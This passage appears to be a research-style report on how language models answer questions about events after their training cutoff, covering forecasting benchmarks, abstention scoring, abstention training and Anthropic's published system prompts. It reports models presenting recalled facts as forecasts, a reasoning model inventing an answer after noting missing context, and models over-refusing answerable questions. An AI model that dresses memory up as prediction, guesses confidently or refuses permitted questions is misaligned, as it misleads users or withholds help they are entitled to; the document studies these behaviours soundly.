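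The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says its forecasters barely changed their estimate on a question about the Federal Reserve after prominent news, because the Fed itself had signalled nothing, and they were right. It argues that an AI system that relies on market prices would have moved with the market. Good Judgment also says language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it calls the sample small.

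### Forecasting without the news

A model that answers from memory has none of this recent information. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how well older models predicted events without it. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, turns each day's news into questions about what would happen next. One asks which US state would report the country's second human case of bird flu. The researchers used 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024. This was the accuracy of three models on questions with four options:

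| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

GPT-4 chose the right answer to 52% of multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, between nine and 20 months after its stated cutoff. Random guessing would get 25%, so GPT-4's knowledge of earlier years helped it predict later ones. If it had stated all its answers as fact, about half would have been false. It would probably do worse without options to choose from, because a language model wrote the wrong options and may have made them too implausible.

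The questions also tend to leave out events that never happen, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because each question comes from a published story. When NIST missed its planned date for the Falcon draft, for example, there was no announcement from which to build a question. A model that tends to assume plans go ahead would therefore score better on this benchmark than it should.

Dai and colleagues also told the models to give definite answers and counted replies such as "I cannot predict the future" as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, refused to answer between 14% and 28% of questions, and its accuracy on true-or-false questions in 2024 was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Much of that shortfall came from refusals, so Mixtral would have scored better on a test that penalised wrong answers more heavily than refusals.

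### When news helps and when it misleads

Forecasting ability also varies by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' cutoffs. The models received each question with its date, first alone and then with up to ten news extracts published before that date. These are the shares of correct answers for two of the four models:

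| Subject | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news | GPT-4.1, no news | GPT-4.1, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Politics | 64% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| Technology | 68% | 68% | 72% | 64% |
| Finance | 56% | 60% | 40% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 52% | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| Sports | 52% | 56% | 60% | 56% |

Each subject has only 25 questions, so one answer changes a result by four percentage points. Still, GPT-4.1 did worse with news in five of the six subjects, and its gain in the sixth, finance, was large.

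In one published error, a model treated a possible policy as if it would certainly go ahead. Without news, the model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85 when asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that called a rise to 150% likely, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. No such tariff took effect by the deadline, so the news worsened the Brier score from 0.02 to 0.42. In another case, headlines about record highs changed a correct forecast about the S&P 500 share index into a wrong one.

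The study's own Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If its stated probabilities had always favoured its own answers, the worst possible score would have been:

(22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 25 = 0.34

Some of its numbers must therefore have meant something else. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, but the scoring formula treats the confidence as the chance of "yes", so a "no" with a confidence of 0.85 would count as an 85% chance of "yes". The published examples include that answer and another "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which only makes sense as the chance of "yes". A flagged answer in conversation could cause the same confusion if it didn't make clear what its percentage referred to.

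News helped more consistently when it was checked first. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, including elections and interest-rate decisions, with outcomes between April and September 2026. One model searched for relevant events, and two others checked them. The system kept an event only if both checkers agreed that it was real and on when it became public. Given these events, the commercial models' probability forecasts improved by 25% on average. Errors also shrank as the outcome drew closer.

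The checks were needed because searches often return articles written after the supposed date of the forecast. Human experts found such leaks in 43 of 500 tasks without the checks and in eight with them. The experts agreed with only 17% of the search model's explanations of why an event would matter.

The simplest extrapolation, repeating the last known value, is sometimes the best. When Tan and colleagues asked for exact share prices, it beat every other method they tried. So a model that answers with the last share price it knows gives a good forecast, provided the user knows how old that price is.

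### Memories presented as forecasts

A forecast about a past event is a fair test of skill only if the model doesn't know what happened. Tan and colleagues found that models did 147% better at predicting share price movements from before their cutoffs than movements from after them. In tests with economic data, telling models to ignore later events did little to prevent this kind of advantage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on a wider range of subjects.

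Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. About 200 were settled before every model's stated cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers in training. The rest were settled after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the models had complied, they would have scored about equally well on both sets.

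The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not much harder. A comparison between two models supports the same conclusion. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204.

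The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for models to ignore.

Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash show the difference between recalling and forecasting. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 1 and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the necessary agreement. That was the remaining obstacle to Finland's membership, and neither parliament had removed it by the date in the instruction. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025, the model had no outcome to recall. It noted that about one country had been signing each month. If signings occur at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a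 given month is:

1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63

The model's final forecast was 0.67. No country signed that month, so the forecast scored 0.45, but it was a reasonable estimate and the model presented it as one. If the model had relied on the same calculation to tell a user in July that another country had joined in June, that statement would have been false.

An automated check found no explicit reference to later events in more than 98% of the models' written explanations. Models trained to reason at length made slightly fewer such references, but the gap between their scores on the two sets was larger, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the other models. Labelling an answer a forecast or arguing for it carefully does not show that a model is forecasting. GPT-5, for example, presented remembered economic figures as predictions when given a past date.

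*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tests two ways to improve such instructions. In *self-recall*, the model first writes one sentence restating its assigned cutoff. In *question-recall*, it first writes a short overview of relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The hardest questions concern consequences of later events that the question doesn't mention. A question about air travel in 2020, for instance, would require a model with an assigned cutoff of 2019 to leave out the pandemic. On questions of this type, the models chose the answer appropriate to the assigned cutoff this often:

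| Model | Basic instruction | Told to think step by step | Self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning leads a model to bring up relevant facts from after the assigned date. The recall steps avoid this by limiting the model to about a sentence.

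The researchers also built a test from 900 events between the 13th and 21st centuries. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was always "no". The success rate rose from 72% with the basic instruction to 90% with both recall steps. However, a model that denied every event would have scored 100%, since these results include no events from before the assigned cutoff. The improvement could partly come from the model saying "no" more often regardless of an event's date, which would be a serious fault in an assistant that already tends to deny real news.

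Even with both recall steps, models ignored the assigned cutoff in about a third of the harder cases. The tests also don't involve probabilities, so they don't show how much of the gap Li and colleagues found would remain.

### From a contest to a conversation

In a forecasting contest, the question makes clear the outcome is unknown, and the bot must state a probability. A user who asks "Has the board finalised the rule?" seems to want a report. The assistant may have no current date or search results, and nobody will score its answers over many questions. Contests measure the model's estimate, not whether it chooses to disclose it, so a model that correctly puts the chance at 80% can still tell the user "yes".

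Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems usually get the best results, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Alexander leaves open how well AI forecasters will handle less conventional questions.

Better forecasting would reduce the number of false statements without making the remaining ones easier to spot. If a model that states its best guess as fact improved from 80% to 90% accuracy, it would mislead half as many users, but those users would have less reason to expect a mistake because the model would have been right more often before.

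These results show that a model can often supply the estimate that a flagged answer needs, but the estimate is more useful on some subjects than on others. In Karkar and Chopra's test, GPT-5 without news was usually right about geopolitics but did little better than a coin toss on sport. A user who asks who won last night's match would therefore lose little if the model said that it didn't know.

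## Training and testing models to abstain

On most tests, a model that answers "I don't know" when asked who won last night's match scores no better than one that names the wrong team. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still guess after post-training. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance could still rank below a fair answer with some invented details.

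Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If two models have learned the same facts, the one that always guesses will rank higher than the one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Developers tune their models to do well on these rankings. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for hallucination won't remove the incentive to guess, because the many tests that reward guessing will outweigh them.

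### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The average score for a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

A guess with probability p of being right scores above zero on average only if p is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A guess with a 0.5 chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and one with a 0.8 chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

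Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. India's JEE does this, and the American SAT used to. Some hallucination tests also use such penalties, but most don't mention them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want prompts to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do best at every level of caution. They want this added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on.

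The solvent rule shows how the penalty would affect a projected answer:

| Answer | Chance of being true | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| The board finalised the rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It also survived in court and took effect on time | 0.512 | 0.512 | −0.95 |
| The same story with an exact publication date | About 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.8 |

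The threshold strongly discourages the invented details that make a projection convincing. But it still rewards the model for stating flatly that the board finalised the rule, although the model has no record of this. A projection can be likely enough to pass the threshold, and the scoring doesn't distinguish confidence based on a past trend from confidence based on a record of the event.

### Confidence in an outdated fact

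A threshold also works only if the model's confidence reflects the chance that its answer is out of date. A fact with a 5% chance of changing each month is only 46% likely to be unchanged after 15 months, but a model that doesn't account for the elapsed time will give the old answer with full confidence. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so such answers score 0.46 − 0.54 × 3 = −1.16 on average. Stating the threshold wouldn't help, because the model's confidence would still be above it.

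Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities can be a useful guide to how likely its answers are to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result showing that, after pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. This result doesn't mean the probabilities accounted for events after the training cutoff. A model could be well calibrated on questions about 2020 and still be badly overconfident about who holds an office today.

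Training with penalties could teach a model to allow for such changes, but only if some of the training questions concern events it hasn't seen. Questions about real events are hard to reuse because those events soon enter the training data of newer models. One way around this is to write questions about invented future events.

### An invented world up to 2035

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, by Zheng, Shao and colleagues, is mainly about adding new facts to a model that has already been trained. The researchers used language models to invent events between 2030 and 2035, including typhoons, a football World Cup, a UK general election, the founding of four cities and a global economic crisis. They kept existing plans, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Human checkers then removed contradictions, such as two disasters in the same place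 at the same time, and edited about 35% of the people, places and other entities. The work took roughly 350 hours.

Training had the following stages:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote news articles about the invented events, and a smaller model went through further pretraining on them.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote questions, each with a better and a worse answer, for preference training.
3. The smaller model went through more preference training on general-purpose questions, to protect its other abilities.

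Preference training teaches a model from pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. The version used here, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model so that it favours the better answer over the worse one more strongly than it did before this training.

The pairs about invented events were of several kinds:

| Subject of the question | Better answer | Worse answer |
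|---|---|---|
| An event from the articles | The correct fact | An outdated fact, an invented fact, a denial that the event happened, or an abstention |
| A missing detail, such as the temperature on the day of a disaster | A summary of what the model knows, and a statement that it lacks the detail | An invented detail |
| A different event, dated 2030–2035 | No record exists, with an optional guess labelled as one | A confident invention |
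| A different event, dated 2036 or later | The date falls after the model's cutoff of December 2035 | A confident invention |

The pairs in the first row discourage needless refusals, which a model trained only on the other rows could easily learn. The last two rows are directly relevant to invented developments because the "different events" never appeared in the articles. A model has no older version to repeat, so it must either abstain or make something up. In the final mixture, 20% of the pairs rewarded abstention, 30% rewarded correct answers about the new events, and 50% were general-purpose.

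### Gains and losses

The researchers taught three small models 542 facts and tested them on 258 questions that they should decline. Some concerned unfamiliar events before or after the end of 2035, and others asked for missing details. Two ordinary benchmarks, the exam-style MMLU-Pro and the trivia test PopQA, measured whether the models had lost existing knowledge:

| Model | Abstention, before → after | MMLU-Pro, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
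|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% → 83.3% | 44.5% → 43.8% | 33.0% → 31.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% → 65.9% | 40.9% → 37.4% | 19.7% → 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% → 74.8% | 38.9% → 36.5% | 19.9% → 18.9% |

On answerable questions about the new events, the trained models scored 74%, 65% and 79% respectively. Abstention improved by six questions for Llama and 21 for Gemma, but OLMo declined to answer 29 fewer questions than before. All three scored slightly lower on the ordinary benchmarks.

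These results are weak evidence of how the models would answer a question about last month's court ruling. A date in the 2030s is obviously in the future for a model trained in the early 2020s, which may be why the untrained models already declined most of the questions. A real user may ask about an event a few weeks after the cutoff, or give no date. Zheng and colleagues don't report a separate score for events after 2035, so it is unclear whether the models learned the cutoff date or just became more cautious. The 542 facts were about natural disasters and sport, not regulators, courts or elections.

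Smaller experiments with Llama and 150 facts show how easily training can remove abstention. When the model learned only from the news articles, without preference training, it abstained on 1.4% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 83% before any training. The Mistral model that became freer with its guesses after further pretraining may have changed for the same reason. The order of the preference training also mattered:

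| Order of preference training | Accuracy on new facts | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Event pairs first, then general pairs | 86% | 70% or 83% (the paper gives both) |
| Alternating at every training step | 90% | 3% |
| Alternating every 100 steps | 78% | 83% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model in the second row, which almost never abstains. This is a small example of Kalai and colleagues' argument. The researchers suspect that mixing the data so finely diluted the examples of abstention. In another experiment, raising the share of abstention pairs from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy on the new facts by 6.2%.

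A model that learns to abstain on one kind of question may not abstain on another. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on time-sensitive questions, some of which had no valid answer. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o, but the trained models generalised poorly to other domains. A model that has learned to decline questions about invented typhoons might still invent a safety board's decision.

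### Testing abstention on changed facts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption or have no known answer. The researchers tested 20 models, and another model judged whether each response counted as an abstention.

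One category, "stale", covers questions whose answers have changed since training. The researchers compared two versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions, from 28 October and 18 December 2024. If the correct answer had changed between those dates, the model was supposed to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 95% of the questions in this category, and the researchers describe performance on it as saturated, meaning there is little room for improvement.

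The high score is less reassuring than it looks because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and so can't show which facts changed in autumn 2024. If the model gives the same sensible warning about a fact that didn't change, the benchmark counts the warning as needless. The benchmark also counts a fact that changed in mid-2024 as answerable, because both versions of FreshQA contain the new answer, even though the model's training data could only include the old one. The researchers applied the latest cutoff of any model in the test to all of them.

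In one published example, Qwen 2.5 was asked for the audience score of the latest season of a television series. It gave September 2023 as the date of its last update and suggested checking the review site. In another, OLMo 7B was asked which incumbent president had most recently lost a bid for re-election. It named "President Hillary Clinton" and described her as having lost to Donald Trump in 2016. That answer is invented, but it isn't a projection, because the training data covered the election. Models that answered more questions correctly in FreshQA also tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed, so a higher-scoring model is not necessarily safer to ask about recent events.

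### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Models trained for extended reasoning, known as reasoning models, did worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average abstention where appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
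| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly. Longer reasoning generally made s1.1 more accurate on mathematics and science but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse.

The models often identified the problem in their reasoning but answered anyway. In one test, the researchers removed the background from a math question, leaving only "How many bolts in total does it take?" In its reasoning, s1.1 first wrote that it needed more context. It then concluded that the question must be about the Golden Gate Bridge, considered other structures, and gave 1,000,000 as its final answer. A model could likewise write in its reasoning that a rule might have changed since its cutoff, and still give the user the old rule.

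The researchers suspect training that rewards only verifiably correct answers. Such training would directly give the model the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Their own figures suggest that this is at most part of the cause. They tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training. DPO raised average abstention from 43% to 53% in the smaller model and from 57% to 67% in the larger one. The stage that rewarded correct answers then lowered it by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also abstained almost as often as GPT-4o (66% compared with 69%).

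A newer study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), found a similar weakness in reasoning models from six families and attributed it to their reasoning training. Its questions lack details needed to answer them, so they don't test knowledge of recent events. To abstain when asked whether the board has finalised its rule, a model would have to recognise the gap in its own knowledge, because the question itself is complete.

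### The cost of refusing too much

A model can avoid every false projection by refusing every question about the present, but most of those refusals would be unnecessary. Suppose users ask 100 such questions and ten of the answers have changed since the cutoff. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that always gives the last known answer scores 90 − 10 × 3 = 60, while one that always refuses scores 0. If 40 answers have changed, the first model scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, and refusing is better. The two strategies score the same when 25 answers have changed. Refusing every question therefore makes more sense for share prices than for statutes, which change less often.

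Models also abstain when they have been given the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests how well models answer from supplied documents in Japanese and English. Averaged across the two languages, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the model that correctly abstained every time the documents contradicted each other. It was similarly cautious about news from after its cutoff.

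Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put facts about their invented events into the prompt instead of training the models on them. The models still declined to answer 44% of questions about the events' consequences. An assistant that has learned to refuse questions about future dates may keep refusing after a search has found the information, which would undo much of the benefit of retrieval.

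### Refusing, dating or projecting

Refusal isn't the only honest answer. A model can also give the last known state with its date, or add a flagged projection. Current tests often fail to distinguish these answers, or reward a flat guess above all of them. Suppose that the board has in fact finalised its solvent rule:

| Answer | Right-or-wrong grading | Judge in AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know whether the board has finalised it." | No credit | Abstention |
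| "My information ends in June 2025, when it was a proposal." | Probably no credit | Abstention |
| "A final rule is likely by now, but my information ends in June 2025." | Depends on the grader | Abstention |
| "Yes, the board has finalised it." | Correct | Not an abstention |

The judge is instructed to count an approximate answer with a warning about the cutoff as an abstention. This is reasonable for a test of overconfidence, but it gives developers no reason to prefer such an answer to a bare refusal. *AbstentionOPSD*, published in November 2026, uses the same judge on models' final responses.

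A plain refusal is best when the model has no useful estimate, as with the result of last night's match. Giving the last known state with its date takes few words and helps the user more, because it shows what to check and how far back to look. However, the model must know the date of its information, which models often get wrong. A projection labeled as one helps most when an institution follows a regular pattern, but a hurried reader may take "likely by now" for a yes. For legal or medical questions, the dated answer seems the safer default, with a projection added only when the model has a good reason for it.

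The training pairs in *Parallel Universes* would partly discourage this, because they reward only a plain refusal for events after the cutoff. Refusing makes sense for invented typhoons, whose outcomes nobody could estimate, but for a proposed rule whose comment period has closed, it would leave out a forecast that the user might want.

Some studies score parts of a projection that the model has flagged as one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) grades the clarification a model gives after it refuses, which earlier abstention benchmarks were not designed to assess. Forecasting contests grade only the estimate. Qian and colleagues came closest to scoring the whole by recording whether a model called its chosen economic figure a guess, but their models had to choose the figure from a list and gave no probability.

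Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete, since people also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. Testing flagged projections directly would require free-form answers to questions about events after the cutoff, including some about plans that fell through. Graders could check whether each answer gave the last known state and its date and labelled the rest as a projection, then score any stated probability against the outcome. The label needs its own score because, as the solvent rule showed, the Brier score alone gives an honest 80% only a slightly better score than a flat "yes".

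## System prompts that state the cutoff and the date

Developers can also use a system prompt, which requires no retraining, to give a model today's date and its training cutoff, tell it to warn users that its information may be old, and describe events it couldn't have learned about. Anthropic publishes system prompts from its Claude apps going back to at least July 2024, so readers can see how its instructions changed. The prompts are evidence of what Anthropic wanted its models to do, but they don't show how often the models did it.

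### Answering like a visitor from August 2023

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026), the Chinese page for an older model, includes an English-language prompt dated 12 July 2024. The prompt gives the current date and states that the model's knowledge was last updated in August 2023. It instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would if talking to someone from the current date.

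Suppose a law student had asked Opus 3 on that day what the Supreme Court had decided about *Chevron*. The Court had overruled the doctrine two weeks earlier. An informed person from August 2023 would know that the Court had agreed to hear *Loper Bright* that May and that it usually decides such cases by the following summer. A reasonable reply would be: "The Court took a case on this in 2023 and has probably ruled by now. It may have limited or overruled *Chevron*, but I don't know the result."

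That is a flagged projection. The role limits the model to what people knew in August 2023, without which it might describe a ruling as if it had read one. The date shows that eleven months have passed, so the model is less likely to assume that the case is still pending.

However, the prompt doesn't require the flag. It only says that the model "can" mention its position in time when relevant. It requires a warning about possible hallucination only for answers with a lot of precise detail about very obscure subjects, and it tells the model to omit the warning if the information probably appears many times on the internet. A real Supreme Court ruling would appear many times, so the model could omit the warning for a ruling it invented.

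Anthropic kept the same wording in the version of 29 May 2026, when the model's knowledge was 33 months old. A fact with a 5% chance of changing each month would have had a 57% chance of being unchanged in July 2024, but only an 18% chance by May 2026. Because software fills in the date, a model that took the date into account would become more cautious without anyone editing the prompt.

### Neither confirming nor denying

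Later prompts contain explicit rules for events after the cutoff:

| Model | Date of prompt | Stated end of knowledge | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2024 | July 2024 | Don't answer with certainty, and never imply that they are rumours |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | End of January 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | End of January 2025 | Search for more information |
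| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that need a search, and don't guess |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 November 2026 | End of January 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that need a search |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | End of May 2026 | The same as for Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Haiku 3.5* (2024) forbids the model to suggest that an event after its training cutoff is unverified or inaccurate, because the model "can't know either way". ChatGPT's answer about the capture of Maduro, given more than a year later, would have broken this rule.

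The prompts from 2025 and 2026 still give the model the role of an informed person from the past, but they add instructions for questions about current affairs. The model should give its latest information, warn that things may have changed, and point the user to web search. For the solvent rule, this would produce an answer with a date: "In June 2025 this was a proposal. I can't confirm that the board has finalised it, so please check." The instructions still allow the model to add that a final rule is likely, but they lead to that estimate less directly than the 2024 wording did.

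A rule against denying claims also makes it harder for a model to reject hoaxes. If a user repeats a false story about last week and search is off, the model should not reject it just because it has no record of the event. The 2026 wording leaves some room for judgement, since Opus 5's prompt states that the model "often can't know" about later events, whereas Haiku 4.5's stated that it can't. A model could still reject a story in which someone who died in 2020 takes office in 2026.

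Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds an instruction about specific names, figures and facts. If the model can't verify one, it must admit this when giving it, and if it has no real basis for one, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The board's usual pace is some basis for expecting a final rule, but not for naming 12 November as the publication date. The instruction therefore covers the kind of detail that makes a projection convincing. Opus 5's prompt of 9 November doesn't include it.

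Other instructions favour short answers. Haiku 3.5's text-only prompt limits caveats to one sentence, and the 2026 prompts ask for brief disclaimers and tell the models to mention the cutoff only when relevant. One sentence is enough to say how current an answer is, but the model first has to recognise that the answer may have changed. The examples in the prompts are mostly news, elections and officeholders. Opus 5's prompt asks for a warning wherever information "could be superseded", which would also cover statutes and technical standards. But the model may still not see the need for a warning when asked whether a tenant's email is a valid objection, because that doesn't look like a question about current events.

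Under Opus 5's prompt, the model should answer legal questions with facts and add that it isn't a lawyer. The tenant wouldn't learn from that disclaimer that section 574b might have changed. Anthropic's rule for children's over-the-counter medicines, which is in the October 2026 version but not July's, is stricter. The model must not give a dose from memory if it can't find the product's label through a search. A similar rule for legal deadlines would prevent some outdated answers, but the model would also withhold many correct ones.

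### Instructions on when to search

In October 2025, Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to search for current news without asking the user's permission, and to take special care with events that either happened or didn't, such as deaths, elections and appointments. If such an event has happened, an answer that assumes nothing has changed would be wrong. Anthropic also told the model not to make overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof", which discourages it from treating an empty search as proof that nothing happened.

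Haiku 4.5's prompt from the same month and the 2026 prompts instead tell the model to suggest that the user turn search on. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions for current models are ones it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, so outsiders can't see what those models are told about when to search. The change in the published prompts therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has become less keen on searching.

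A model may have other sources of live information even when web search is off. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) tells the model to look for a suitable tool before it reports that something is unavailable. For example, if a user asks whether "my team" won last night, the model should find out which team the user means and then fetch the score, which is far more useful than a warning.

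### A notice about one suspension

Anthropic also writes some events into its prompts. On 9 August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates to 24 July. It covers these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access to both to comply with US export controls |
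| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

All of this happened after the end of May, when Opus 5's reliable knowledge stops. Suppose a user asks in August why Fable 5 disappeared for part of June. Without the notice, the model might deny that Fable 5 exists or was suspended, or it might accept the premise and make up a plausible reason, such as a technical fault. With the notice, it can give the dates and the cause.

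Anthropic also tells the model that it knows about the events "only from this notice". A model that has read about many export controls could easily add the officials involved, the legal provision and the industry's objections. If it takes the statement seriously, it has reason to treat those details as guesses. Anthropic also warns that "things may have developed" and tells the model to search for newer information or, if it can't, to suggest Anthropic's website. This guards against the model assuming that nothing has changed if, say, a user asks in October whether the controls have returned.

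Text written to keep a model up to date can become outdated. The notice was unchanged in the 9 November version of the prompt, more than four months after the last event it mentions. Another passage explains that safeguards may send a Fable user's question to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic described that arrangement as "very recent!" in July, and the phrase is still in the November version.

Not every model receives the same notices. The published Opus 4.7 prompt of 9 November doesn't mention the suspension, although that model's knowledge ends even earlier. If a user asks about it, the model's only guidance is the general rule to neither confirm nor deny. Fable 5.1's prompt has no notice either. Its knowledge runs to the end of June, so it may include the suspension but not the return of access on 1 July. In that case, an answer that assumes nothing has changed would be that Fable 5 is still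 unavailable.

Some notices concern events from before the cutoff. The October 2025 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 state that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025, although both models' stated knowledge runs to the end of that month. According to Willison, without a similar line in its prompt, Claude 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won in 2020. If this is right, the line was there to stop an old fact from overriding a newer one. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

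The 2026 prompts also correct a likely error in which a model treats a closed helpline as still open. They direct the models to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because another organisation, NEDA, has permanently disconnected its own. Old web pages may still list NEDA's number, and someone in distress might call it.

Notices in a system prompt can cover only a tiny share of the events after a model's cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues used about seven news questions per week. At that rate, the November prompt would contain about 160 notices for the 23 weeks since Opus 5's cutoff, and would still leave out most changes to laws and standards.

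The general instructions can help where no notice exists. The Opus 5 prompt doesn't mention the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, but negotiators had provisionally agreed to the delay before the model's cutoff. If an employer asks in September whether the rules apply, the model could follow the prompt and answer, "Negotiators agreed in May to postpone them, but Parliament and the Council still had to approve the delay. I don't know whether they did." The employer would then know what to look up.

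### Reliable knowledge and training data

The prompts from October 2025 onwards state what Anthropic calls the reliable knowledge cutoff, which can fall months before the end of the training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both dates. The gap between them varies by model:

| Model | Reliable cutoff in the prompt | End of training data |
|---|---|---|
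| Claude Haiku 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Before 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The entry for Opus 5's training data follows from the notice, which describes events from 9 June onward and states that they all happened after that data ends. The other dates in the last column come from Anthropic's support page, except the date for Fable 5.1, which comes from that model's reference page.

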